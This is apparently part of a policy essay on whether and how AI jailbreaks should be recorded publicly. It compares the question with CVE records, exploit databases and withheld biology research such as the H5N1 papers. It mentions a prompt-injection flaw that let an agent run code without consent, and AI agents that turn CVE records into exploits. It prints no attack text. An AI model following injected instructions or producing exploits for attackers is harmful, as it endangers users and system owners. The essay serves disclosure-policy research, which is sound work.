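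### The case for a record nobody can suppress

An ordinary web page stays up only as long as its author, its host and the authorities over them allow it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, so if any one of several parties can block something worthwhile, the most pessimistic party decides. If five parties could each take down a useful report, and each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly doing so, the report would disappear 41% of the time. Some of those parties also have a stake in removing it, such as a vendor with sales to protect or a government that may prefer to keep quiet about a weakness in a system it relies on.

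Once a jailbreak is in a permanent record, no one can remove it. This gives the author some protection, because there is little point in threatening someone to make them remove it. A dated entry also preserves credit for the finder even if the developer later announces the same discovery as its own. Years afterward, a court or a historian could check which failures were public when a company called its model safe. These concerns are realistic, because vendors ignored or dismissed private reports of software flaws for years.

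Records also disappear without being censored. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* found that 38% of webpages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. Price (2024) reports in *New Report From Pew Research* that the same analysis found a quarter of all pages that existed at some point between 2013 and 2023 were gone by October 2023. Usually only the individual page had disappeared, and the rest of the site still worked.

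Historical examples also support publishing against the consensus. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues raise this example as an objection to their own advice and concede that following the advice might not have made history go better. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its opposing case on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful dissenters better than harmful ones, and that outsiders affected by a decision might deserve a vote too. The second reply accounts for Ellsberg's case fairly well, since the American public had a strong claim to know about the war.

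The comparison with Ellsberg supports publishing the fact that a jailbreak exists more than publishing the jailbreak itself. Readers had to see the Pentagon Papers to learn what the government had hidden, but they don't need the attack text to learn that a model failed. A permanent notice with a hash of the text is enough for that, and it also preserves the finder's credit. But if the vendor says the attack never worked and the only copy of the text has disappeared, the hash can't prove that it did. A finder can reduce that risk by leaving copies with several other parties, but then has to trust them.

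In the worked example, an irreversible post is worth roughly 6r less than a retractable one, where r is the share of the large harm that retraction would avoid. At 30%, the loss is 1.8, or 18% of the benefit. Suppose suppression would eliminate the whole benefit while attackers kept their copies. Permanence would then be worth the loss if the chance of suppression were above 18%, which is plausible for a finding that embarrasses a powerful company.

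But both options in this comparison involve publishing immediately. A finder who waits, learns that the harm is mild and then publishes permanently gets the same protection against suppression. Fear of suppression is a reason to hurry only if someone can silence the finder during the wait, for instance through a confidentiality agreement.

### Errors that nobody can remove

A public record that is hard to remove also preserves its mistakes. Lewis and colleagues describe a 2013 case in which researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralize. The researchers withheld its genetic sequence for safety. Other laboratories later received samples and contradicted the claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues use the case to warn that too much secrecy can delay checks on whether a danger is real. The case also shows that careful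 specialists can be wrong about their findings, and jailbreakers often publish with far less checking.

On a blockchain, a correction has to be a new entry, and a reader who reaches the old entry through a link or screenshot may never see the correction. If someone had added the disputed Fable 5 answers to a permanent list of the model's failures, they would all still be there, even if Anthropic was right that some of them did not come from the model.

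Large contests could produce many such errors. Suppose language models judged a contest as large as Stormrae's, with 64,526 prompts and five real successes, and wrongly declared success in one of every 1,000 failed attempts. This error rate is illustrative, and it would be rather good for an automated judge. At that rate, the permanent record would contain about 65 false successes and five real ones.

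False claims are worse when they are about people. A permanent entry might accuse a named researcher of stealing a jailbreak or selling it to criminals. A court could award damages but would struggle to get the entry removed. A company that publicizes a correction will probably reach its customers, but a private person who does so spreads the accusation further. Anyone who can pay the fee can usually write to an open blockchain, so some false entries may be deliberate.

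Anyone who can remove a lie about a researcher from a record can also remove a true report about a vendor, so no permanent record can fully protect both the researcher and the public. Its designers can limit the damage by requiring someone to reproduce each result before adding it, and by excluding accusations against individuals.

### Whether posting online is reversible at all

A skeptic might accept the worked example but object that r is already near zero for anything posted online, so formal permanence changes little. The objection is serious because people widely copy popular jailbreaks and attackers keep their own copies.

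Pew's findings are weaker evidence against the objection than they appear, because Pew Research Center drew its sample from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web that had already captured each missing page. The study shows that pages often become hard to reach, not that every copy disappears. But r measures how much harm a retraction prevents, and making a text hard to find can prevent some harm even if copies remain.

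How much harm deleting a published jailbreak prevents depends on who would use it. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), publication most helps people who can apply a finding but couldn't discover it themselves. Lewis and colleagues add that publicizing even an easily discovered hazard can be risky when there are many unsophisticated attackers. A skilled attacker will search the archives for a deleted jailbreak or rebuild it, but someone who would have used it only after seeing it in a news feed probably won't.

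Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, makes a similar argument about biology. When researchers assembled the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA, experts already knew this was possible, but journalists explained the dangerous implications to everyone else. Esvelt argues that each new citation or link to a public hazard makes the hazard a little easier to find, even if the citation or link seems almost harmless on its own.

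Courts have also disagreed about whether it is worth restricting something that is already online. In *PJS v News Group Newspapers Ltd*, a British celebrity sought an injunction to stop a newspaper from publishing details of an extramarital affair that had already spread on the internet. The Court of Appeal lifted the injunction in April 2016 because it thought the order no longer served a useful purpose. The Supreme Court restored it a month later by four votes to one. The UKSC Blog reports that the majority thought intense coverage in the English media would be far more intrusive than what was already online. Lord Toulson dissented, arguing that the form of publication should not matter much once the information was widely available.

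HSF Kramer's *Supreme Court upholds celebrity injunction* (2016) explains that judges treat confidential information differently from private information. For confidential information, it matters how much has already come out. A jailbreak is like private information in that each new reader is another possible attacker, much as each new reader of a celebrity's story is a further intrusion on the family. It is also like confidential information, because a single capable attacker may be enough to cause the large harm, and stopping the next thousand readers would then achieve little.

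In July 2018, a federal judge in Seattle faced the question with more dangerous material, design files for 3D-printed guns. The order in *State of Washington et al v. United States Department of State (2018)* temporarily blocked a federal agreement to allow their distribution. The Federalist (2018) criticized the judge for finding that irreparable harm was likely even though the files had been easily available online for years. Neither case measures r. At most, they show that some judges thought there was still harm to prevent.

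Retraction can also backfire. Lewis and colleagues warn that a loud, late attempt to suppress a hazard draws attention to it and reveals to attackers which approaches experts fear. In that case, r can be negative. The objection is right about famous jailbreaks, for which r is probably close to zero, but wrong about many obscure ones, for which a quick and quiet deletion might prevent most of the harm. An author can't always tell in advance whether a new jailbreak will become famous.

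Even if r were zero for every online post, that would not be a reason to publish. In the worked example, publishing now would be worth 2.2 on either a website or a blockchain, while waiting would still be worth 6.48. The skeptic would be right that a blockchain adds little to the harm, but ordinary posts would then need as much caution as permanent ones.

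## What CVE and exploit databases store, correct and withdraw

The software security community has kept lasting public records of dangerous flaws for decades, mostly without including working attacks. The largest is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which since 1999 has cataloged publicly known software vulnerabilities under unique identifiers, such as CVE-2021-44228 for Log4Shell. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the program with US government money. Nearly 500 organizations, called numbering authorities, assign the identifiers and write the records. Many of these organizations are software makers writing about their own products.

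### From reservation to publication

A CVE record begins when a numbering authority reserves an identifier. The details stay private, but the finder, the vendor and any coordinator can use the identifier as a common name for the flaw during an embargo. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, give the first chance to assign an identifier to the authority with the most appropriate scope, often the product's maker. But a maker can't keep a known flaw off the list by ignoring it. If a vulnerability is already public and that authority refuses or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a supervising organization decides whether the vulnerability exists. If it does, another authority has to assign the identifier.

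Once an authority discloses a CVE identifier, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. When published, the record must link to at least one other public page about the flaw, such as the vendor's advisory. It must also name at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type or cause of the flaw, and describe it in English. It should also list the fixed versions.

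None of the required fields in a CVE record holds exploit code. The description only has to distinguish the flaw from similar ones, so most records are at level 2 of the six-level scale and some are at level 3. The record format has an optional field for information about exploits, and authorities can link to other people's pages that contain working exploits. The owners of those pages can remove the exploits without changing the record.

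The CVE Program weakens this separation by encouraging authorities to submit the linked pages to services such as the Internet Archive, so that the links keep working. This is sensible for an advisory, but if the page contains a working exploit, archiving it makes the exploit harder to withdraw.

### Amendment, dispute and rejection

Authorities should correct serious errors in a record and update it when something important changes, such as when a fix comes out. They can merge two records that turn out to describe the same flaw, or split one that covers several. Updates often come quickly. For one AI-related flaw listed in GCVE, a European vulnerability database, an authority reserved the identifier on September 23, 2026, published the record on October 13 and updated it the next day.

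Vendors sometimes deny that a flaw exists. Anyone can dispute a record, and if the dispute has substance, the record gets a "disputed" tag and an explanation, which CVE Program members must display with the rest of the data. The tag can be temporary or indefinite, according to *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the program's podcast, We Speak CVE. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) describe disagreement over indefinite tags. One proposal was for a group with several perspectives to make final rulings, while others thought readers were better off seeing both positions and deciding for themselves. A similar tag would have suited the disputed Fable 5 screenshots.

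An authority can also reject a record, usually because it duplicates another or because there was no vulnerability after all. NVD's *Vulnerability Status*, a guide from the US government database that builds on the CVE list, explains that the number stays on the list so users know the identifier is invalid. But ManKier's manual page *cve-reject* warns that rejecting a published record removes the data that the authority and other contributors supplied, and the authority has to give a reason in its place. The CVE Program (2017) announced that from July 17 of that year a rejected identifier could change to another state at any time, because some users had been treating rejection as permanent.

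The official page doesn't show what a record used to contain, but the program's public GitHub repository preserves earlier versions. Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, used that history to count rejections for runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026). Of 40,480 records with a 2025 label, authorities had rejected 1,545 without publishing them, mostly for housekeeping reasons. They had rejected another 85 after publication and 18 after both publication and a dispute, together about one record in 400. A further 120 were still tagged as disputed.

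In practice, the identifier is permanent, the description can be corrected, and withdrawn text remains readable in the history. This does little harm because the withdrawn text was rarely an attack. Stale copies are a bigger problem. The documentation of Open WebUI, an open-source interface for language models, criticizes machine-written summaries of CVE records and urges database operators to stop showing them once a record is rejected.

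The CVE list is permanent only because institutions maintain it. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its government contract was about to expire, and The Record later reported that board members were still asking to see the terms of the $57.8 million agreement. Other organizations have copies of the data, so the old records would probably survive a shutdown. But nobody would have clear authority to correct them, and the CVE Program's rules are meant above all to prevent records that can't be corrected.

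### Databases that hold working exploits

The security training company OffSec maintains Exploit-DB, a public archive of attack code. Anyone can submit an exploit or a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates a flaw without necessarily doing damage. OffSec marks the entries it has tested and found to work. A typical entry contains the complete code, the name of the vulnerable software and the CVE identifier, if there is one. Exploits for flaws that vendors patched years ago stay available.

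OffSec can delete an entry from the Exploit-DB website, but this would do little to withdraw the exploit, because users can keep the whole collection on their own computers. They can do this with SearchSploit, a tool included in Kali Linux, a popular operating system for security testers. Although nobody designed Exploit-DB to be an irreversible record, it is one in practice.

Metasploit is a program for running exploits. HD Moore started it in 2003, and the security company Rapid7 has owned it since 2009. Contributors submit exploits as modules, which the maintainers review before adding them. Each module has a reliability rank, and the top rank is for exploits that should never crash the target. The maintainers sometimes retire a module, typically because a better one has replaced it, but it remains in the project's public code history.

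Both projects are for penetration testers, whom organizations hire to attack their own systems, and for administrators who want to check that a patch worked. Criminals use them too. The security company Recorded Future reported that Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, a commercial testing tool, accounted for about a quarter of the malicious control servers it identified in 2020. The figure doesn't show how many attacks would have happened without the tools, since a capable group could have written its own.

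Most CVE records have no exploit attached. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, looked at roughly 75,000 vulnerabilities published since 2013 and found public exploit code for only about 4% of them within a year.

The people who fix flaws want exploit code. Several speakers at a July 2026 CVE Program forum on AI and vulnerability discovery asked finders to send proof-of-concept code, tests and proposed patches, because false and duplicate reports were wasting maintainers' time (CVE Program, 2026). But they wanted these included in the report to the maintainer, who can use them just as well if they are never published.

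### GitHub's removal of the Exchange exploit

On March 2, 2021, Microsoft released emergency patches for flaws in Exchange, its email server software, that attackers were already exploiting. Eight days later the Vietnamese researcher Nguyen Jang posted proof-of-concept code on GitHub, which Microsoft has owned since 2018. GitHub removed it within hours because the attacks were continuing.

GitHub had a reasonable case for removing Jang's exploit. Microsoft counted nearly 400,000 Exchange servers at the start of March and said that a little over 100,000 were still vulnerable on March 9. But the most dangerous attackers didn't need Jang's code, since the security company ESET had already found at least ten hacking groups using the flaws. Critics also noted that a patch had been out for over a week and that GitHub hosted many exploits for other companies' products. Another researcher published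 an exploit within days, so the removal probably delayed unskilled attackers by less than a week, though even that may have helped with so many servers exposed.

After a public consultation, GitHub adopted a new policy in June 2021 that explicitly allows exploits and malware for research but prohibits using the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical damage. If attackers are using GitHub to deliver code in an ongoing campaign, GitHub can restrict access to that code, normally by requiring a login. It treats removal as a last resort and lets owners appeal. Jang's code would probably have stayed up under this policy, since the attackers weren't using GitHub to deliver it.

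The new policy depends on an operator that can add a login page and later remove it, and a blockchain has no such operator.

### Whether disclosure speeds up fixes or attacks

The best-known evidence that disclosure helps comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010), which used records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus to study how disclosure affected the time vendors took to patch. Disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws than to less severe ones, and faster to disclosures by CERT/CC than to disclosures by others.

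This supports Schneier's claim that vendors act when they expect publication, but it doesn't show that the publication has to include an exploit. CERT/CC generally published descriptions rather than attack code, and vendors responded to it faster than to anyone else.

The results on attacks are more mixed. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) studied attacks on honeypots, computers that researchers set up as bait. Attacks gradually increased after a flaw became public. If a vendor patched a flaw that was not yet public, attacks spiked and then declined, presumably because the patch showed attackers where to look. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks.

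Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) come closer to measuring the effect of detail. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, they used alerts from companies' intrusion detection systems to compare flaws that had received full disclosure with those that had received limited disclosure. Full disclosure made the first attack come sooner and spread attacks to more of the target companies, but it did not change the total volume of attacks. So the main harm was lost time, which matters a great deal to defenders who still need to install a patch and less to those who already have.

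*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraș, 2012) reports a much larger number. The study used data from 11 million computers to examine 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by between 2 and 100,000 times. The range is so wide partly because some flaws had very few attacks beforehand. Criminals may also have rushed to use flaws that were about to lose their value. Still, the result is hard to read as evidence that publication is harmless.

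Most of these data are from before 2012, and finders did not choose at random which flaws to disclose in full. The studies suggest that vendors patch faster when they expect publication, and that extra detail helps attackers act sooner. A record like CVE's keeps most of the effect on vendors while helping attackers less.

### How much AI has shortened the gap

This compromise assumes that turning a description into an exploit takes skill and time, and AI has weakened that assumption. Ullah and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, gave a team of AI agents 841 CVE records from 2024 and 2025. The agents produced verified exploits for 428 of them, at an average cost of $2.77 each. In August 2025 researchers Efi Weiss and Nahman Khayet reported a system that produced exploits for published flaws in 10 to 15 minutes, for about a dollar. Models have since become much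 stronger. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own.

It is harder to say how much this has changed real attacks, because AI is speeding up a process that was already fast. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time from a patch to the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 5 days in 2023, before models could do much of this work. VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, found that 32% of those it added in the first half of 2025 had been exploited on or before the day their CVE records appeared, so those attackers can't have been reading the records.

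Governments have nevertheless shortened their deadlines. Under a 2021 directive, US federal agencies usually had two weeks to fix a recent flaw that attackers were exploiting. *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes a Microsoft SharePoint flaw that agencies had three days to fix.

AI has also uncovered far more flaws to fix. Epoch AI (2026) found more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity CVE records in June 2026 as in any month before the Mythos Preview announcement. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to maintainers of open-source software and knew of patches for 629. Maintainers may have fixed many of the others without Anthropic hearing about it, but the backlog suggests that the bottleneck is now fixing flaws rather than finding them. Speakers at the CVE forum offered some reassurance, saying that attackers use only a small share of disclosed flaws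 and that disclosures are growing much faster than exploitation.

Leaving the exploit out of a record may therefore delay attackers by days, when it used to delay them by weeks. It still helps against people who can't or won't run an AI agent, and against those whose model refuses to write the exploit.

### Which AI flaws get a CVE identifier

Flaws in the ordinary software around a model fit the CVE list well. For example, GCVE lists one in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a package for building AI agents. A crafted prompt could make an agent run code without a person's consent. The record lists the affected versions (all before 0.8.5) and includes advice to upgrade.

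The flaw is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker gets a model to follow instructions that its developer or user never gave, often by hiding them in a document it reads. MITRE's weakness catalog has an entry for prompt injection, though a note on the entry suggests that jailbreaking may need a different class. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, classified about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 and judged about 1.6% relevant to AI, mostly because of traditional software flaws in AI products.

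Jailbreaks mostly fall outside the CVE system. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE identifiers to flaws in its own products but excludes jailbreaks, which it handles through separate safety channels. It also generally doesn't reserve identifiers for problems on its own servers, because these don't require customers to do anything. Both exclusions apply to a jailbreak of ChatGPT. Anthropic became a CVE numbering authority on July 28, 2026. *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) describes its scope as covering the software, services and open-source projects it develops, which leaves unclear whether jailbreaks are included.

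NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives the fullest argument against assigning CVE identifiers to jailbreaks. NVIDIA would assign an identifier to a model only if the model failed at its intended function in a way that broke a security property, and the problem was specific enough to that model for an identifier to help users fix it. In NVIDIA's view, a jailbroken model meets neither condition, because it is applying its parameters exactly as training left them, and all models are susceptible. NVIDIA places the fault in the application that didn't catch the malicious request. It makes an exception for models that someone deliberately sabotaged during training. In 2025, the CVE Program's AI working group similarly told the Board that most issues are in applications rather than models.

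This argument works better for a bare model than for a commercial chatbot. Anthropic and OpenAI supply both the model and the application, which includes safeguard classifiers. A jailbreak that exploits a particular mistake in how a classifier processes its input resembles a software bug. NVIDIA also has some interest in how people assign blame, because it sells much of the hardware and software that models run on, although blaming frameworks and applications doesn't obviously benefit it.

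The CVE rules don't mention jailbreaks and could be read to include or exclude them. The authorities that assign CVE identifiers may not refuse one solely because a product uses AI. The program's definition of a vulnerability includes conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", and authorities that can't decide whether something qualifies should lean toward assigning an identifier. But the rules advise against treating the bypass of "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A safeguard classifier is imperfect detection by almost any standard. On that reading, most jailbreaks don't qualify, though a universal jailbreak that defeats a classifier altogether might.

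Without a shared identifier, researchers can describe the same AI problem in different ways, which Zafran, a security vendor, argues makes defenders slower to detect and fix it. Zafran sells products for managing such problems, but the complaint is fair. Developers have begun to borrow other parts of the system for tracking software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) notes that Anthropic modeled its draft severity scale on the one used for those flaws.

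### What the AI databases record instead

Several databases accept reports that the CVE list doesn't. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, catalogs ways AI systems can fail. The AI Incident Database collects accounts, largely from the press, of harm that AI systems caused or nearly caused. Mozilla's 0DIN offers bounties for jailbreaks and other flaws in generative AI, so it comes closest to an exploit database for models.

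Longpre and colleagues compared these three with nine other reporting systems.

| | AVID | AI Incident Database | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Sorts reports by | Domain | No set taxonomy | Attack tactic |
| Accepts anonymous reports | No | Yes | No |
| Coordinates with other organizations | No | No | Yes |
| Allows public disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The databases differ because they serve different purposes. An incident record has to show that something happened, which it can do without explaining how to repeat it. 0DIN sorts attacks by tactic, which is more useful both to developers trying to block an attack and to people choosing one. It is also the only one of the three that coordinates with other organizations, which matters most for a database of attacks that may still work.

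None of them has the standing of the CVE list. A journalist can expect a serious software flaw to have a CVE identifier, but jailbreaks have no equivalent. *Position* (2024) argues for an independent third party to monitor the reporting of AI security incidents and guide the affected organizations.

AVID's parent organization may be partly sympathetic to NVIDIA's view. Two of its members co-wrote *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). The paper criticizes people who test AI systems for concentrating on flaws in individual models and neglecting the larger systems around them. But it concludes that testers should broaden their work, and it doesn't suggest ignoring the models.

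### Where the software analogy fails

A CVE record is useful mainly because it lists which versions people need to replace. The Amazon flaw affects every version before 0.8.5, so an administrator can check the installed version and know whether to replace it. A jailbreak has no such range, because a developer can change a hosted model's classifiers without changing the model's name, and the same prompt may work through one product and fail through another. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and even the user's location, but most reporting systems collect only the model's name.

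Counting jailbreaks is also difficult. The CVE rules give separate identifiers to flaws that a vendor can fix independently. With software, someone can usually tell by reading the code whether two flaws are independent. Nobody can reliably tell whether two differently worded prompts exploit the same weakness in a model, so a thousand variants could become one record or a thousand. If the same prompt works on four companies' models, which share no code, the rules would favor four identifiers.

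Jailbreaks also work only some of the time. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) points out that a problem in a machine-learning model must meet a statistical threshold to count as valid. Software exploits can be unreliable too, which is why Metasploit ranks them, but the faulty code is either present or absent. With a jailbreak, the success rate is most of the finding. If attempts are independent, a prompt that works 20% of the time has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

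The same problem makes it hard to record that a jailbreak is fixed. Suppose a tester tries the prompt 20 times after a fix and it fails every time. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, and at that rate an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within five attempts. A field marked only "fixed" would be misleading, so the record would need the number of attempts, the number of successes and the date.

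The most important difference is that the description of a jailbreak may itself be the exploit. For most software flaws, the description and the attack are separate documents, and turning one into the other takes real work. The CVE list can be permanent and public because it holds only descriptions. Some software flaws come close to being exceptions, such as Log4Shell, which an attacker could trigger with a short line of text. Jailbreaks are usually like this, because the clearest description of one is the prompt itself.

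A jailbreak catalog could still follow CVE and leave out the prompt, but it would lose more than CVE does. A CVE record can identify a flaw by naming the faulty component, whereas "a role-play prompt that worked on this model in May" could describe hundreds of attacks. Readers would struggle to tell whether a new report was a duplicate, or whether a developer's fix applied to the recorded jailbreak or to a similar one.

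## Withheld and redacted research in biology and AI

Biologists had to deal with descriptions that can also serve as instructions long before anyone jailbroke a language model. A paper on a dangerous virus includes a methods section so that other laboratories can repeat the experiment, but a malicious reader can use that section too. In a few well-documented cases, researchers or governments withheld part of a finding.

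In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. *Types of information hazards* summarizes Bostrom's categories. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing people to something already known.

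An exact attack prompt is a data hazard. A prose description of the technique can be an idea hazard, and a news story about a jailbreak from an old forum post working on a new model is an attention hazard. Redaction removes the data but often leaves the idea. It can also draw more attention, because readers learn that someone thought the missing part was worth hiding.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reported versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. H5N1 rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. The teams wanted to learn whether the virus could evolve airborne spread in nature, so that health officials could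 watch for it.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee, to review both papers before publication. The board deliberated for five and a half weeks, with hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* (first published in *Nature* in May 2012). On November 21, 2011, it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. Official statements in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) record that the members were unanimous and knew of no precedent in the life sciences. The recommendation wasn't binding, but the government adopted it.

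Michael Osterholm, a board member, defended the decision by saying, "You can't unring a bell." The board had faced a similar decision in 2005, when it recommended full publication of two papers on reconstructing the 1918 Spanish flu virus. Its acting chair, Paul Keim, later wished it had taken more time.

The journals were willing to consider redacting the papers only if the full details could still reach the flu researchers who needed them. Nobody found a way to arrange this. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 participants to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted versions under tight security. They concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these papers because no organization had a system for deciding who should get the details, delivering them to laboratories around the world and keeping them confidential. They also pointed out that the teams had used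 familiar methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

The law made selective sharing even harder. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* explains that under US export controls, anyone who wants to share unpublished research information with people abroad needs a license, even for a conversation. Open publication removes that requirement, so if the papers had been redacted, sharing the details with foreign health officials would have required a license. NIH director Francis Collins told the board that freedom-of-information laws in other countries were another obstacle, presumably because a foreign agency might have to release whatever it received. Redaction was also a diplomatic problem, because countries where H5N1 was circulating had recently agreed to share virus samples, and some of their officials saw redaction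 as the United States keeping the benefits to itself.

### The board's reversal

The board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012, to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 votes to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term, that the data could improve surveillance of wild viruses, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The minority thought Fouchier's paper could be used directly to cause harm. They also doubted that health officials could benefit from it soon, because existing surveillance was too weak to catch a dangerous strain before it spread.

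The reversal is only weak evidence that the details had been safe to publish. By then, members had learned that selective sharing was impossible in practice, so they had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Kenneth Berns, another member, says in *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) that the board "couldn't make redaction work" and that no agency was willing to take on the task. Keim and several colleagues would still have preferred to publish with controlled access. Osterholm complained that the presentations at the March meeting were one-sided. Another member admitted wondering whether it was wise to vote against NIH, which funded both the flu research and many board members. That member voted to publish both papers and attributed the vote to conscience.

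Still, the four months between the two decisions were useful. The board heard new data on how the virus was evolving in the wild, and Fouchier clarified that the altered virus was less deadly to ferrets than some readers had assumed. Quasi-option value measures the worth of this kind of information, and the board could act on it because its first decision was reversible. It is hard to say how much the wait hindered flu surveillance. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after which nothing the six dissenters learned could undo publication.

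The board tried to prepare for the next case. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) acknowledged that the choice was still binary, between open publication and heavy restrictions such as classification. It listed four signs that a finding may need different treatment:

- It creates a risk of substantial harm to people or animals.
- The harm could come soon.
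- Countermeasures are missing or inadequate.
- Misusing the finding takes little extra information or skill.

A working universal jailbreak for a weakly defended model could meet all four, depending on what the model can help with. The draft also suggested that it might be right to delay publication until effective countermeasures are widely available. That delay could last indefinitely if nobody finds a fix.

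### The botulinum toxin sequence

The researchers who withheld the botulinum sequence in 2013 had chosen a similar end point. Botulinum toxin is among the most poisonous substances known. According to CIDRAP's *Novel botulinum toxin less dangerous than thought*, the California team feared that someone could use the genetic data to make the toxin before an effective antitoxin existed. CIDRAP calls this a rare case of researchers voluntarily limiting publication.

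GBH's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later found that the antitoxin in the US emergency stockpile neutralized the toxin after all. This removed the reason for secrecy, and scientists released the sequence. Withholding it had caused some delay, but if the team had published it immediately and the stockpiled antitoxin had failed, no one could have withdrawn the sequence from the laboratories and databases that had copied it.

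In this case, the CDC waited two years to receive the bacteria from the public health department that had identified them, and until then the government's own experts could not test whether the danger was real. The delay came from slow sharing with a qualified laboratory, which is a separate problem from keeping a sequence out of a journal. Someone who finds a jailbreak has less excuse for such a delay, since they can send the prompt to an independent tester in seconds.

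### Control before publication

In both biology cases, people began arguing about publication after the work was finished. The NSABB warned in 2012 that this was too late, and US policy has since moved toward earlier control. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", roughly defined as experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous in listed ways and could seriously harm society. An independent body must review projects that might come close to this definition. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the ban as the first explicit prohibition of such work.

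The policy replaces one from 2024 on dual-use research, which is legitimate research that could also be misused. It lists information hazards among the possible harms, and a project's safety plan can include warning journals before submitting a paper. But it leaves decisions about finished manuscripts largely to the journals, whose editors "could consider" a stricter review. It doesn't set up the controlled-access system that the NSABB asked for in 2012. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will cause confusion.

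The ban mostly excludes work done purely on computers. The government will instead convene a group to monitor developments involving both AI and biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

Controlling research before it starts would be much less effective against jailbreaks. Altering a flu virus takes a specialized laboratory and usually a grant, so a government can stop much of the work by refusing to pay for it. Finding a jailbreak often takes only an account and some persistence. A funding ban would stop some academics but not hobbyists, and would also discourage people who report what they find. So the decision about what to publish matters more for jailbreaks than it now does for American pathogen research.

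### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly plausible text, but released only a small version of it. The company feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. In May it adopted what it called a staged release, putting out larger versions one at a time. It released a version about half the size of the full model in August and the full model in November.

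Each of these releases was irreversible, but the pauses let OpenAI reconsider the next one. In its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019), the company said it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a research partner's findings or misuse of the August version could change this. Someone who finds a jailbreak could also release information about it in stages, first disclosing that it exists, then describing it once the developer has responded, and finally deciding whether to publish the exact text.

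OpenAI concluded that staged release, combined with sharing models with selected partners, was likely to become a foundation of responsible publication in AI. *GPT-2 1.5B release* lists what the company learned from the staged release, beginning with a survey by partners at Cornell University in which people found the model's writing convincing. The company also said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean either that the caution worked or that the model was never dangerous, and OpenAI was assessing its own policy.

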